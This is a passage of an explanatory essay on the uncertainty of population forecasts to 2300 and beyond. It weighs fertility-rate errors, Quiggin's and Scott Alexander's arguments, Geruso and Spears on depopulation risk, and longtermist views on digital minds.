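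The bottom of that range depends on a judgement about politics. Raftery and Ševčíková assumed that world fertility would not go below 1.2, or stay near it for long, because people would act "well before that point" to avoid extinction. They put this corrective feedback into the model by hand. It may be a sensible guess, but no society has yet shown such a response, and without it the range would reach much lower. Basten and colleagues declined to give any probabilities beyond 2100 because they judged that too little is known about future technology and living conditions.

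Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, projected a continuing fall in births rather than a constant level. They found that the number of children under five per adult aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5 percent between 2019 and 2024, and assumed it would fall another 7.5 percent every five years. World population then falls to 2.8 billion in 2124 and 360 million in 2174, and humans are extinct by 2394. The forecast extends a five-year trend for 370 years. By 2124 the assumed ratio is about a fifth of today's, which corresponds to roughly half a child per woman worldwide, less than South Korea's record low. The forecast also requires birth rates to fall toward zero in every group, including high-fertility ones such as the Amish.

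### How finely would anyone need to know the birth rate?

Small differences in a constant fertility rate compound over ten generations, or about 300 years. If replacement is 2.1 children per woman, births fall to about 7 percent of their starting number at a rate of 1.6 and about 21 percent at 1.8. At 2.2, they rise to about 160 percent.

An error of 1 percent in the fertility rate, if it lasts, becomes an error of about 10 percent in births after ten generations. To forecast births that accurately, a forecaster would have to know average fertility over three centuries to within about 0.02 children per woman.

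Even the present fertility rate is uncertain. Swanson and Tayman list three recent estimates for the world: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. Held constant for ten generations, the highest gives about 50 percent more births than the lowest. The National Research Council found an average overshoot of 4.5 percent after 20 years in industrial countries. A fertility error of that size, lasting ten generations, would inflate births by more than half.

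Forecast errors partly cancel when they change direction from one generation to the next. If fertility misses the forecast by 10 percent in each generation, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, births after ten generations are typically off by about a third. But if the forecast is wrong about the level where fertility settles, the errors all go in the same direction. After ten generations, births would be 2.6 times the forecast if fertility were 10 percent higher than expected each time, and about a third of the forecast if it were 10 percent lower.

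These problems don't affect the claim that a population shrinks for as long as fertility stays below replacement, because that claim is arithmetic. But the long projections can't establish how large the population will be on any particular date, and they give no good reason to think that fertility will stay on one side of 2.1 births per woman for three hundred years.

### More people in 2100 than in 2000

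Many people who doubt the alarm about falling birth rates don't look as far ahead as 2200. In *Are pro-natalists living on the same planet?* (John Q, 2025), the economist John Quiggin argued that on any plausible projection the world will have more people at the end of this century than at its beginning. Even if the whole world became like South Korea, he wrote, population in 2100 would be about 6 billion, the same as in 2000, when he "did not feel as if there were too few people about".

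The main projections support Quiggin by a wide margin. The UN projects 10.2 billion people in 2100, and even the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected 8.8 billion. His worst case is less well supported. Basten and colleagues' scenario with one child per woman, which is more than South Korean women now have, gives 4.5 billion. Quiggin also counts on most of today's 2 billion children being alive in 2100, but by then they will be about 75 to 89 years old.

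Readers of his post objected that time won't stop in 2100. One of them, Salem, wrote that concern about births has to be long-term because population trends take so long to reverse. The table above supports this. With one child per woman, the population in 2100 is 4.5 billion, about the same as in 1980, but it is falling by more than 2 percent a year and reaches 460 million in 2200.

Quiggin's argument is therefore a good answer to predictions of a shortage of people this century, but it doesn't rebut a forecast for 2200. The rebound scenarios still support him, because if a recovery that starts as late as 2125 leaves about 8 billion people, the world has some time to find out whether low fertility lasts. It has less time if fertility falls faster before 2100 than the UN expects.

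### Is 2100 a real year?

In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that "2100 is not a real year" and that thinking about it at all is a mistake. He expects a technological singularity before then, a change so profound that speculating about what comes after it is pointless. He thinks it will probably come from AI, and otherwise from genetic engineering for intelligence. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that neither will cause one by then.

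AI has advanced a lot since he wrote this. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. AI systems also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. This counts heavily against forecasts in which a shrinking world runs out of ideas, since those assume that only people make discoveries. It has much less bearing on how many children people will want or who will look after the old.

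Alexander's 5 to 10 percent is itself a long-range forecast, and there is no past singularity to check it against. Accepting it would cut the weight a planner gives to depopulation by a factor of ten to twenty. Even a 5 percent risk can still be worth preparing for, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

His argument also applies to reassuring forecasts. Very capable AI might make children much cheaper to raise, or it might give adults even more attractive alternatives to having them. If we can't tell which will happen, there is no guarantee that the population will be fine. Yet in the same essay he calls the idea of extinction through underpopulation "100% false" and says that population will keep rising for the next 80 years. The UN now expects a peak in the mid-2080s, about twenty years sooner.

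### Would a small population be in danger?

The case for caring about 2300 comes mainly from longtermists, who think the effects of present choices on the distant future matter enormously because so many people could live then. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrated how many with stick figures that each stand for 10 billion people. He would need about five million figures if 10 billion people lived on Earth at a time for 500 million years. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears reply that he would need three if world fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020, because fewer than 30 billion people would ever be born after today, compared with about 120 billion so far.

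They don't expect the arithmetic to hold down to the last couple. Their worry is that a much smaller population would be easier to destroy. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A larger economy supports more specialists and produces more ideas, so a small one may be poorer and less able to make complicated things such as new vaccines.
2. Some dangers cost the same to avert however many people they threaten. Deflecting an asteroid is an example.
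3. If incomes per head are equal, a tax of 0.1 percent on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a tax of 50 percent on 10 million.
4. Humanity might develop technology that makes birth rates irrelevant, but its numbers could shrink too far before it does.

The asteroid example is valid, but it concerns a very distant date. Geruso and Spears calculate when yearly births, now around 140 million, would fall to levels at which they think economic complexity might be at risk:

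| Lasting fertility rate | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2235 | 2270 |
| 1.2 | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.5 | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.66 | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.8 | 2495 | 2660 |

At a fertility rate of 1.2, the world would still have nearly 3 billion people in 2280, though more than half of them would be over 65. A world population that halved every 40 years would not fall to 10 million until around 2600. A billion people would need a 1 percent tax to fund the same asteroid defence that 10 billion could fund with a 0.1 percent tax.

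Geruso and Spears write that it makes little difference which of these fertility rates the world settles on, because in every case humanity has few births left. This is true of the total number of births, but in a race between depopulation and technology, the gap between 2270 and 2660 could decide the result. A longer decline also leaves more generations in which birth rates might recover.

Other longtermists doubt that birth rates will determine the long-run population. They think people will probably be able to create digital minds within a thousand years, and that these minds could copy themselves easily and live where human bodies can't. The number of such minds would depend on computers and energy, and hardly at all on how many babies were born in 2100. They argue that even if the chance of digital minds were only 10 percent, those futures would contain so many more people that they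 should dominate any estimate of the stakes. They add that high-fertility groups could end a decline, and that shelters or emergency food supplies protect against catastrophe more directly than extra births do.

This reply needs a longer forecast than the one it answers, and that forecast has no track record. It also assumes that research continues long enough to produce digital minds, which Geruso and Spears doubt. The disagreement is therefore mostly about dates. If world fertility settles at 1.66, births stay above 20 million a year until about 2345, so researchers would have more than three centuries before the population became as small as Geruso and Spears fear. If it settles at 1.0, they would have about two centuries. Either period seems long given the recent pace of AI progress, but Geruso and Spears are right that nobody should be confident that it is long enough.

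### What to do with a forecast nobody can make

Calculating the cost of carbon emissions to 2300 requires some population figure, even without a forecast, and a constant population is as much an assumption as a shrinking one. For this purpose, a wide range of population paths is better than a single one.

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour higher births, because the range from 2.3 to 25.8 billion people includes both overcrowding and depopulation. Nater concludes from it that the world should aim for the lower end by removing barriers to family planning and education. The same study puts the chance of below-replacement fertility in 2300 at 90 percent, and Geruso and Spears draw on it to argue that depopulation deserves more attention.

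Ignoring a scenario because it is uncertain can do harm. Basten and colleagues repeat a story about Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, who supposedly answered a warning about pensions in the early 1960s by saying that people would always have children. Soon afterwards German fertility began to fall, eventually reaching about 1.4 children per woman, and the pension system came under severe strain. Treating a scenario as certain can also do harm, as it would have if a British government had closed schools in 1937 in response to one.

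The sensible response depends on what would be lost by acting on the scenario if it turns out to be wrong. Better birth statistics and research into why fertility is falling cost little and would be useful either way. Geruso and Spears ask mainly for research, and compare current knowledge of depopulation to climate science in the 1960s. Using the 0.7 percent figure, waiting twenty years for better evidence would make the eventual population about 13 percent smaller, a real but recoverable loss.

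These projections could not justify forcing people to have children. Geruso and Spears say that such policies have done terrible harm without changing overall fertility, and they report a public health colleague's warning that politicians would use the threat of depopulation to justify more of them. Ehrlich's forecast of famine, which covered only ten years, became an argument for forcing people to have fewer children.
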